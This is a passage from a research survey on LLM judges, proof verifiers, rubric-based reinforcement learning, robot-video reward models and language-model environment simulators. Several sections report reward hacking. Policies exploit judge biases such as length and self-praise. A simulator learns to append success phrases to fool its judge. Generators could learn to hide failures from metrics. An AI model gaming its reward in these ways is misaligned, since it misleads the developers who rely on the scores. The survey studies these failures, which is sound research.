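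Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between an answer's extra length and the verdict in all 21 judges, and they contrast this with much larger effects reported in 2023. *PRIMEAPE* examined pairs that human annotators called a tie but for which the judge picked a winner. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of these pairs, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Length may matter most when a judge has little else to separate two answers. The effect also varies by judge, with GPT-4o-mini favouring longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and Qwen2.5-7B favouring them slightly less than people did.

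Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical range of 10–25% for this preference. The size is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. Research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) links the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. That would explain why a judge from another company reduces the bias but may not remove it. There is little evidence on whether newer models have reduced it.

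Some of these biases do more damage than others during training because a policy can exploit them. It can write longer answers or imitate a style the judge likes, but it can't choose which slot its answer appears in, and rubric scoring has no slots.

### Trained proof verifiers

Proofs written in ordinary language are the most favourable case for a trained judge, because a proof is either valid or not, everything needed to check it is on the page, and experts mostly agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite about 90% agreement between graders at contests that mark proofs only as right or wrong.

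In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade mathematical proofs. They started with 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's errors and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

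Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the errors it lists don't exist. To fix this, the team trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate.

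The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer, which had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A correct proof that the writer recognised as correct earned the full reward of 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the writer accurately described its flaws and nothing if the writer called it perfect.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported errors. If it confirmed none, the proof received full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. In the team's spot checks, the labels matched experts' judgments well. But a flawed proof also receives full marks if every run misses its error, so training on these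 labels could teach the verifier to keep missing such errors.

On competition problems, the final system kept 64 candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded its best proofs as complete for 20 of 24 problems: 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other four, the system typically identified the real faults. This is strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide search, but four unsolved problems are too few to estimate how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

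*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Experts labelled 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems, and the researchers asked models available in July 2026 to judge them. They also trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter open model, using about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs as extra correct examples. As at DeepSeek, the reward depended on both the verifier's verdict and whether its reasons matched the experts'.

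| Verifier | Test set | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 888 proofs | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 888 proofs | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 888 proofs | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 888 proofs | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 94 held-out proofs | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Trained verifier, one pass | 94 held-out proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% |
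| Trained verifier, eight unanimous passes | 94 held-out proofs | 79.4% | 15.0% |

The researchers removed proofs that were easy to judge, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. But a search system would encounter many hard-to-judge proofs, because it discards proofs with obvious mistakes and keeps plausible ones. If 100 of 1,000 proofs were valid, the trained verifier would pass 79 valid proofs and 135 invalid ones, so 63% of the proofs it passed would be invalid.

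Models also reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if the explanation matched the experts', GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Skill at writing proofs helped models reject invalid ones, but it wasn't enough. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs, but most of the invalid proofs it accepted contained such errors.

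Ospanov and colleagues tested how well language models award partial credit. They planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared the models' marks out of 7 with experts' marks. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and large differences in marks lower the score more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, while every model scored below 0.70 against the experts, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Unsolved problems have no reference solution, so the lower figure is the relevant one for research.

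Translating the proof into Lean lets the kernel check the reasoning, so the verdict on it doesn't rely on the judge's opinion. *LeanSide* (2026) combines the two approaches and compared its verdicts with experts' on 137 proofs. It rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete proof, but it rejected 15 of the 56 correct ones. The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means the same as the original or, as *FaithSieve* (2026) points out, whether it concerns the same step of the written proof. A language model usually makes those comparisons, so the result still depends on its judgment of the translation.

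### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

A judge's accuracy before a policy is trained against it doesn't show how well it will perform during that training. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

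They described the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed R(d) = d(α − β log d). The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best of n answers would help most at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers, and further search would make the true result worse. The researchers fitted the formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak.

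The fall in the gold score means that the proxy is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds. In M and Karmakar's bell-curve model of imperfect recognition, extra search brings smaller and smaller gains but never a loss. Gao and colleagues point out that simple random noise in the proxy would likewise leave the gold score rising.

Rubrics show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge costing 20 times as much also graded the model's answers to new questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge may also be too harsh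 or too lenient, but a constant bias would shift all its scores in the same direction, so it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

Part of the cause is that the same criteria earn the same reward at every step. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Yang and colleagues therefore hid a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. With half the criteria hidden, the same 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Scores still declined during training, but by less.

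Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and asked three frontier models whether the answers really met them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions:

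- accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion;
- crediting a claim that the answer implied but never made;
- accepting a related topic in place of the specific point.

Using a stronger judge cannot fix a bad rubric. On the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. The trained answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or other faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer might mislead.

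Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to trace a bad result to any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias by adding a bonus to the reward for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward without the bonus then stalled or fell. Self-praise did the most damage. On a medical benchmark, ordinary rubric training raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, which is also when developers are least likely to notice the bias.

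Some judges have passed answers with no content, such as a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. A judge retrained on such answers, labelled as wrong, falls for the tricks in its training data much less often, but the retraining doesn't protect against tricks that developers haven't yet seen.

### Judges of robot video

A vision-language judge that grades generated robot videos has a harder version of the same task, because it must also work out what happened. Companies have trained many reward metrics for video generators, mostly to measure how good a clip looks and how well it fits the prompt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used two of these metrics, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, to train video world models of robots. The rewards stayed within a narrow range, and the videos barely improved.

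The researchers found clips that scored well without showing the task done properly. In some, blur or an obstruction hid the mistake, and the metric gave 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. In others, the robot hardly moved, the background lacked detail, or the motion broke physical laws. A generator trained on such a metric could learn to hide failures, which would add to the optimism bias of robot world models.

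The team then collected 60 clips that should have received no reward: 57 showed failures and 3 didn't show enough to tell. Both metrics gave all 60 a positive reward. This count overstates the problem, because a metric whose scale starts above zero will give almost any clip a positive score, and GRPO responds only to differences within a group. But the result does rule out treating a positive score as a pass.

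Asking a general vision-language model to score the clips directly was little better. Doubao 2.1 Pro gave a positive reward to 50 of the 60, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 57. Li and colleagues therefore built a judge that works in stages. It first describes the video without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction can't suggest what the robot did. It then lists what the task requires, checks disputed moments against the original frames and motion-tracking software, and gives separate marks for the task (T), the physics (P) and the picture (V). The reward is

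(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P).

With this formula alone, a video of a completely failed task would still get a reward of 0.30 if its physics and picture were perfect. The most effective part of the design was a rule that sets the reward to zero if the task clearly failed or the video doesn't show enough to tell. Adding this rule cut the number of wrongly rewarded clips from 48 to 0 with Doubao and from 51 to 3 with Qwen, without increasing the number of partly successful clips that received no reward.

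The near-perfect result may not carry over to new videos, because the team developed the judge on these same clips and an automatic system supplied the labels. Training with this judge raised three world models' scores by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100 on a robotics benchmark graded by another vision-language model.

### Ensembles, debate and stronger judges

Kwok and colleagues' judge gained little from repeated evaluations, and proof verifiers have the same problem. Kong and colleagues' trained verifier accepted 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass, and 15% still survived eight passes. If errors were independent between passes, only about one invalid proof in 130,000 would survive all eight, so the verifier accepts some wrong proofs nearly every time. Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority vote of 16 attempts improved agreement with experts by only about 5% over a single attempt.

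Panels of different models do better in some settings. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists a study in which a panel agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the specialists' comparison of clinical AI tools, however, a panel's average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, lower than the better individual judges' correlations. Models trained on similar text can share mistakes, which adding more of them to a panel doesn't remove.

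In debate, models argue for opposing verdicts before a judge. Ospanov and colleagues tested a related method in which a model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each argument is. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with experts was 0.63, up from 0.46 with the best majority vote. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 0.66 with both methods. The method also needs a reference solution to compare the arguments with, which is missing where people most need a judge.

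Using a stronger judge helps most. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the number of wrongly credited criteria about sevenfold. But none of these methods makes a judge sound. Even the best proof verifier in the table passes about one invalid proof in seven, and training a policy against it would favor such proofs.

A mechanical check of part of the work can catch errors that language-model judges share. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean and runs two automatic tests. One uses numerical examples to check whether the translated statement agrees with the original, and the other looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. These tests found mistakes that every judge had missed. They work only for statements that a computer can evaluate numerically or that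 already have complete proofs, and a translation can pass both tests while covering fewer cases than the original theorem.

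## Can a language model simulate the environment an agent acts in?

When a language model simulates an AI agent's environment, it writes the replies that a website, terminal or database would send, so the agent can practise without touching the real system. Agents trained this way have improved on real tasks, in some experiments more than agents trained on real software. But success in the simulation is much weaker evidence that the same actions would work on the real system, especially when the simulator has no records of that system to draw on.

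### What the simulator has to remember

The simulator works from a description of the environment and the history of commands and replies. A real computer's replies depend on its state, such as which files exist and which programs are installed, but reveal only part of that state.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The terminal prints nothing, so the simulator has to work out what the deletion changed and remember it, perhaps for dozens of commands. If the agent later asks to see the file, the simulator should return an error message, and printing plausible contents instead would contradict the deletion. If the agent had first copied the file to backup.txt, the simulator would also have to reproduce the original text word for word when asked to show the copy.

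Sometimes the simulator has to invent part of the state. In an example from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), an agent asks an airline's system for a customer's details. The simulator has no customer database, so it makes up an email address, a date of birth and a payment card. This does little harm in practice sessions, as long as later replies are consistent with those details.

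Errors that stay consistent are harder to notice than contradictions. Long and colleagues describe a run in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the agent must put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. While holding box 2, it types "put", a command the game doesn't accept in that form. The table compares a language model's simulated replies with the real game's replies to the same commands.

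| Agent's command | Simulated reply | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| Put box 2 on the table | Box 2 is on the table | Nothing happens |
| Take box 3 from the dresser | The agent picks up box 3 | Nothing happens, as the agent still holds box 2 |
| Put box 3 on the table | Task complete | Nothing happens |

After the first mistake, every simulated reply fits the ones before it, so a search for contradictions would find nothing wrong.

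### Looking one click ahead

Early work used simulation to choose single actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which simulates actions before taking them because web agents can't undo some actions, such as submitting an order. WebDreamer lists a few possible actions on the current page, and GPT-4o describes how the page would change after each one. GPT-4o then scores each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average score.

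On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%. An agent that tried actions on the real pages and then reset the site reached 26.2% but took four to five times as long. Live websites can't be reset this way. On 100 tasks from live websites, simulation raised success from 26% to 37%, although the size of the gain is uncertain with so few tasks. Scoring the actions without simulating them helped much less.

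Simulating two or three steps ahead worked less well than simulating one. In the longer simulations, GPT-4o also had to imagine the agent's later actions. It tended to propose useful-looking clicks that weren't possible on the predicted page, so after a few steps almost every plan looked promising.

### Replaying simulated actions in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could simulate whole tasks. They recorded tens of thousands of GPT-4o's sessions in text environments and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the environment's next reply. They let agents complete tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the success rate of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

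| Environment | Exact next reply, best prompted model | Exact next reply, trained model | Consistency ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The prompted models date from 2025 and each received only three examples. The trained model did well in games with a small set of fixed rules but worse in the shop, where it had to predict which products a search would return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

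The simulator was also less reliable for agents unlike the one that produced its training data. In one SciWorld experiment, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on sessions from four agents raised this to 0.81, probably because weaker agents try odd actions that GPT-4o rarely takes.

Measuring how closely simulated text resembles real text can miss the errors that matter. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted from replies either the item the agent needed next or material it didn't need. Replies missing the needed item scored 0.97 out of 1 on BERTScore, a standard similarity measure, while those with harmless deletions scored 0.86. A GPT-4o judge also ranked the replies missing the needed item higher.

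Their alternative uses a second language model, which stays fixed, to estimate how likely the agent's recorded next action is after the simulated reply and after the real one:

R = −|ℓ_sim − ℓ_real|,

where ℓ is the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in that action. The best possible score is 0. A shop page loses marks if it hides the right product, and also if it makes the product easier to find than it really is. On a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, the harmful deletions scored 0.10 and the harmless ones 0.76.

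Training a WebShop simulator with this reward had mixed results. For each agent, the researchers took the tasks it could solve in the real shop and measured what share were still solved when they replayed its actions from the simulator in that shop. This share rose from 34.5% to 48.3% for the small Qwen3-8B, but only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5. The Qwen3-8B figures match 10 and 14 tasks out of 29, so its gain may come from four tasks.

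Trace2Env, by Long and colleagues, simulates an environment when only logs of the real system are available. A language model turns the logs into a reference book of possible commands, facts to track, rules and examples of real replies. During simulation, the model consults this book and proposes a reply and any changes to its record of the current state. An ordinary program checks the changes before saving them. In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly replied that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the right command ("move") and finished the task.

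The researchers compared Trace2Env with a language model that had only a description of the environment and the history. The last column below is the smallest number of false passes consistent with their success rates.

| Environment | Simulator | Solved in simulation | Solved on replay | False passes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 100 tasks | Prompted model | 97 | 3 | 94 |
| ALFWorld, 100 tasks | Trace2Env | 88 | 85 | 3 |
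| SciWorld, 40 tasks | Prompted model | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| SciWorld, 40 tasks | Trace2Env | 35 | 24 | 11 |

The prompted model passed 97 of the 100 ALFWorld tasks, but nearly all of those passes failed when replayed in the real game. Its total was still closer than Trace2Env's 88 to the 93 tasks that an agent solved in the real game, so similar totals don't show that a simulator judges individual plans correctly. One missing rule could explain many of the failures, because an agent that always types "put" will fail on replay every time. Replay is also a harsh test, since an agent in the real game would see its command fail and could try another. Even so, anyone using the prompted model as a verifier would have accepted at least 94 plans that don't work.

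Logs make a good simulator possible, but only if they cover what the agent will do. Trace2Env built its ALFWorld reference book from 40 successful runs. It built its SciWorld book from 30 runs of a single type of task, which may be why at least 11 of the 35 passes it gave on SciWorld were wrong.

Real software is harder to simulate than these games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced a benchmark of 2,170 real exchanges in seven settings, including terminals, phones and web search. A judge compares each predicted reply with the real one and marks it from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average mark becomes a score from 0 to 100. The paper's own simulator, trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions, scored 58.7, an average mark of about 3.3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The best score on web search was only 37.8, because the simulator would have to know what is on the web. On the terminal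 tasks, Trace2Env later scored 65.4, against 57.7 for the Qwen simulator.

During training, the Qwen simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores from the judge. In a real session, such a reply would indicate success even if the agent had failed. The developers therefore based a tenth of the reward on checks by ordinary programs.

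### Training agents in simulated environments

Training gains are easier to demonstrate than fidelity, because researchers can test the trained agent on real software. Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate office applications and judge whether each task succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in this simulation with reinforcement learning, and a copy of it in the real applications.

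| Training | Tasks using two applications | Tasks using three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the real applications | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulated applications | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The paper's percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the lead over real applications is about five tasks. The researchers attribute the lead to better feedback. When the agent scheduled a meeting badly, the real calendar returned a fixed error message, whereas the simulated one reported that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The simulation may have been better for training because it was less realistic, so a training gain like this doesn't show that a simulator is accurate.

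*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a similar result for web search. Its developers created 1,000 fictional worlds, with facts such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist, and trained an agent to search them. On a real search benchmark, the agent's score for finding correct facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. The simulated search results were designed to leave out full answers, so the agent learned to open the pages. The agent trained on real search learned to open fewer pages, because the short summaries often contained enough. The comparison covered only the first 60 training steps, so longer training might have changed the order.

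The strongest argument for simulated environments is that a developer can create thousands of them without installing any software. The Qwen team used a small pool of real sessions to generate 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, files and scheduling. Training in them raised an agent's scores on two real benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. The scores were 66.7 and 47.8 when a general-purpose language model was the simulator, so most of the benefit depended on a simulator trained to simulate environments.

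Variety alone did not improve the agent. When the team simulated software tools without detailed instructions, the agent's success rate on one benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate rose to 36.1% when each simulation came with a description of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and a script for what should go wrong. The team derived the descriptions and scripts from successful runs in real systems, so the simulation still relied on real environments.

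The strongest argument against using a language model as the simulator is that the agent learns the simulator's behavior, including its errors. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) replies that the simulated facts often don't need to be true. An agent learning to use a weather service needs to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, and it can learn all this from invented weather. That is convincing for general skills, and it fits the gains on real benchmarks, but it doesn't help with behavior specific to one system. For example, when a bank's payment service times out, resending the request is safe in some systems and pays twice in others. A simulator that has no records of that bank has to guess which will happen, and the agent will learn that guess, right or wrong.

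A language model simulator guesses more often as an agent explores. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how its replies stop matching any real system once the agent reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data. One remedy is to keep the environment's state in a real database, so that the simulator looks up a customer's balance instead of recalling or inventing it.

### When real software is the better choice

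Developers can usually run ordinary software in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage. Its replies are correct by definition and often cheaper than simulated ones. Long and colleagues report that each terminal reply simulated by Trace2Env costs about $0.19 and takes about 38 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 practice runs of 30 commands each would cost about $56,000, whereas a real terminal answers most simple commands in milliseconds for almost nothing. The Qwen team doesn't give cost savings as the reason for simulation.

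A developer without a copy of the software can also have a language model write a program to replace it. A mock airline system with a real database keeps every booking, and its designer can check the final state exactly. *EnvACE* (2026) lists several projects that generate such tools and databases automatically. This approach works only where somebody can specify the rules, and the program may still differ from the system it replaces.

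Language-model simulators are therefore most useful for private systems known only from logs, for rare situations, and for actions that are costly or irreversible. Some rare faults, such as a full disk, are easy to create in a sandbox. Making another company's service fail halfway through a large order is harder, but a developer can instruct a simulator to simulate that failure.

Experiments in AI research are a good example of actions that take a lot of resources. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts the results of proposed experiments from records of earlier ones. The system then runs a few of the most promising ones and adds their results to the records, which corrects the predictions for the kinds of experiments the agent is currently exploring.

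*From Word to World* tested a simulator as a final check before irreversible actions. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so the agent simulated each purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks per task, all seven agents did better. Success rose from 61% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 29% to 34% for GPT-4o. Allowing more checks did not always help, and for some agents it erased part of the gain. The experiment did not measure how often the simulator predicted success for a wrong purchase.

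## How do errors grow over long simulated runs?

A learned simulator can predict a single step almost perfectly and still be badly wrong a few hundred steps later, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Developers have slowed this compounding error considerably, and one robot world model now runs for ten minutes without the picture breaking down. There is much less evidence that the events in such long runs match what would really have happened.

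### How a small mistake spreads

A video world model usually learns to predict the next frame of a real recording from the earlier frames and the robot's next action. In a rollout, it predicts from its own earlier frames instead. If it draws the gripper 2 mm too far to the left, the next prediction starts from a scene slightly unlike the recorded ones, where the model is a little less accurate, so the error tends to grow. Eventually the rollout can reach scenes unlike anything in the training data, and the model's accuracy on real recordings is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

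How fast the error grows also depends on what the model simulates. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses a model that adds a limited amount of new error at each step. If the new error is at most ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after k steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. After 100 steps, it can reach 100ε with L = 1 and about 138,000ε with L = 1.1. L is below 1 for a ball rolling around in a bowl, because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it started, and above 1 for a pencil balanced on its tip, because a slight lean decides which way it falls. Robot tasks mix the two. A pushed cup soon comes to rest, but a grasp near the cup's rim may hold or slip depending on a millimetre's difference in position.

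*SmallWorlds* (2025) found a similar range of behaviour when it tested four world models in isolated environments. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, started with low error that then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, error fell over time, probably because the object eventually stopped moving and became easy to predict.

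### Drift, forgotten state and false events

Visual drift is a gradual decay of the picture in which colours shift, textures smear and objects lose their shape. It mostly makes good attempts look like failures, which probably explains the low simulated scores in the Veo study. Viewers can usually spot it.

Errors are harder to notice when the simulator loses information about earlier state. If a bowl leaves the camera's view and comes back empty when it should be full, each frame looks normal on its own. The error can be detected only by comparing these frames with earlier ones, and it can turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

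Errors do the most damage to a verifier when the model shows an event that would not have happened. Suppose a gripper should miss a cup, but the model shows it catching the cup. The cup then moves with the hand and lands on the shelf, as it should after a good grasp. The later frames are consistent with the catch, but none of what they show would have happened. *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows WorldGym turning a missed grasp into a successful pickup. When Ma and colleagues scored generated attempts, they reserved a score of 1 out of 3 for stable videos with the wrong outcome.

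Text simulators also carry errors forward. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an invented fact in a model's internal state. The invented fact persisted when the model fed each predicted state into the next prediction, but its effect faded when the model reasoned about the whole sequence without taking its own predicted states as input.

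### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma (2002), a classic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one. It assumes that the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the maximum score is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, for a policy that earns 1 at every step.

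The per-step error, δ, is the total-variation distance between the simulator's prediction and reality, meaning the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If a cup really has a 30% chance of tipping over and the simulator gives it 31%, δ is 0.01. If the simulator's rewards are correct and its error is at most δ in every state, the simulated and real values of any policy differ by at most

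γδ/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula overstates how large the error can get. It adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after most of the probability is already misplaced. Their bound, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), is the smallest that holds in every case.

| Per-step error δ | Largest gap, original lemma | Largest gap, Lobel and Parr | Maximum value |
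|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |

With an error of 0.01, the original lemma guarantees almost nothing. The tighter version still allows a policy with a simulated value of 90 to have a real value of about 40. If a developer picks the policy that scores best in the simulator, its real value can be lower than that of the best available policy by up to twice the gap in the table.

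The same reasoning applies to a pass-or-fail verdict. After t steps, the real and simulated probabilities overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t. For a half-minute robot task of 300 steps with a per-step error δ of 0.001, the overlap is at least 74%, so the simulated success rate could be wrong by up to 26 percentage points. With δ at 0.01, it could be wrong by up to 95 points. To guarantee that the simulated success rate is within 5 points of the real one, δ would have to be below about 0.00017, or roughly one wrong step in 5,800.

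These limits are worst cases. Lobel and Parr prove that theirs is exact with an example in which the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step in the real environment, while each step in the simulator has a δ chance of moving it to a state with no reward and no exit. Every error in this example is harmful, permanent and in the same direction. Real errors often have none of these properties. The wrong shade of wallpaper doesn't affect whether a cup reaches the shelf, a cup drawn slightly out of place may still come to rest on it, and errors in both directions partly cancel when a developer averages many rollouts. Total variation is also a harsh measure, since a simulator that always places the cup 1 mm from its true position has a δ of 1, the worst possible value.

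But the lemma is too optimistic in assuming that the error stays below δ in every state, because developers can measure it only on the states in their data. A rollout that has drifted into unfamiliar scenes may have much larger errors than those measured.

### Growth in current video models

Ma and colleagues compared 40-second rollouts from several video models with real robot recordings. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match (higher is better), and FVD measures how far the videos are from real ones in appearance and motion (lower is better).

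| Model | PSNR, 0–8 s | PSNR, 8–16 s | PSNR, 32–40 s | FVD, 0–8 s | FVD, 32–40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 174 | 444 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 169 | 300 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 203 | 290 |
| LTX-Video | 13.4 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 217 | 261 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 197 | 321 |
| Wan 2.1 with memory | 19.8 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 35 | 98 |

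Pixel error doesn't grow rapidly in most of these models, but their flat PSNR scores are low. A PSNR of 13 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 22% of the full brightness range, and these models had already lost much of the detail in the first 8 seconds. *SmallWorlds* suggests a similar reason for the slow error growth in its three steadier models, which may gradually lose information about the particular scene and fall back on general patterns of motion.

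### Training on imperfect history

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies reduce compounding error but none eliminates it. One remedy is to make training resemble a rollout, so that the model learns to handle flawed frames. The simplest way is to add random noise to the recorded frames. The Self Forcing method goes further and has the model generate the entire history itself.

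Jeon and colleagues point out a drawback of training a model on its own generated history. Suppose a recording shows a robot's gripper closing on a cup and lifting it. In the model's generated history, the gripper has drifted 2 cm to the side, so closing it should miss the cup. The training target is still the recorded frame, in which the cup rises, so the model learns that an action can have an effect that doesn't follow from the scene. The resulting videos look plausible, but they follow the robot's actions less closely.

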